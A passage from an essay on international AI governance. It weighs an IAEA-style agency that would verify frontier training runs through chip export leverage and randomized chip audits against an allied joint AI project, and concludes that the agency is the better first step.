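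The alternative is an inspection agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In Belfield's version, the agency would help governments align their rules on training frontier AI and monitor whether each government enforced them. Countries that did not comply would lose access to advanced chips. Cutting off access could work because few companies make the necessary parts. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

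An auditor could check for undeclared training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with such a run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating.

A large advantage of such an agency is that armed forces would not have to depend on it for anything. The Pentagon could keep its suppliers, its installed weights and its authority over use, and China's army could do the same. They would give up the largest training runs and some secrecy about their computers, but premises 2 and 3 would be irrelevant because neither military would have to trust an international supplier.

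The agency would still need access to military data centres. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because the treaty behind the IAEA's inspections let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. A similar bargain for AI might restrain everyone except the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build very powerful AI on widely available hardware, which could also make inspections less effective.

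Belfield favors both an agency and an allied project, and they could support each other. If governments can manage only one at first, the agency seems the better choice. A ban on outside training cannot last without inspectors, and an allied project would need some form of inspection to reassure China. The agency could also start work before governments agreed on who should own a joint model or which armies could use it.
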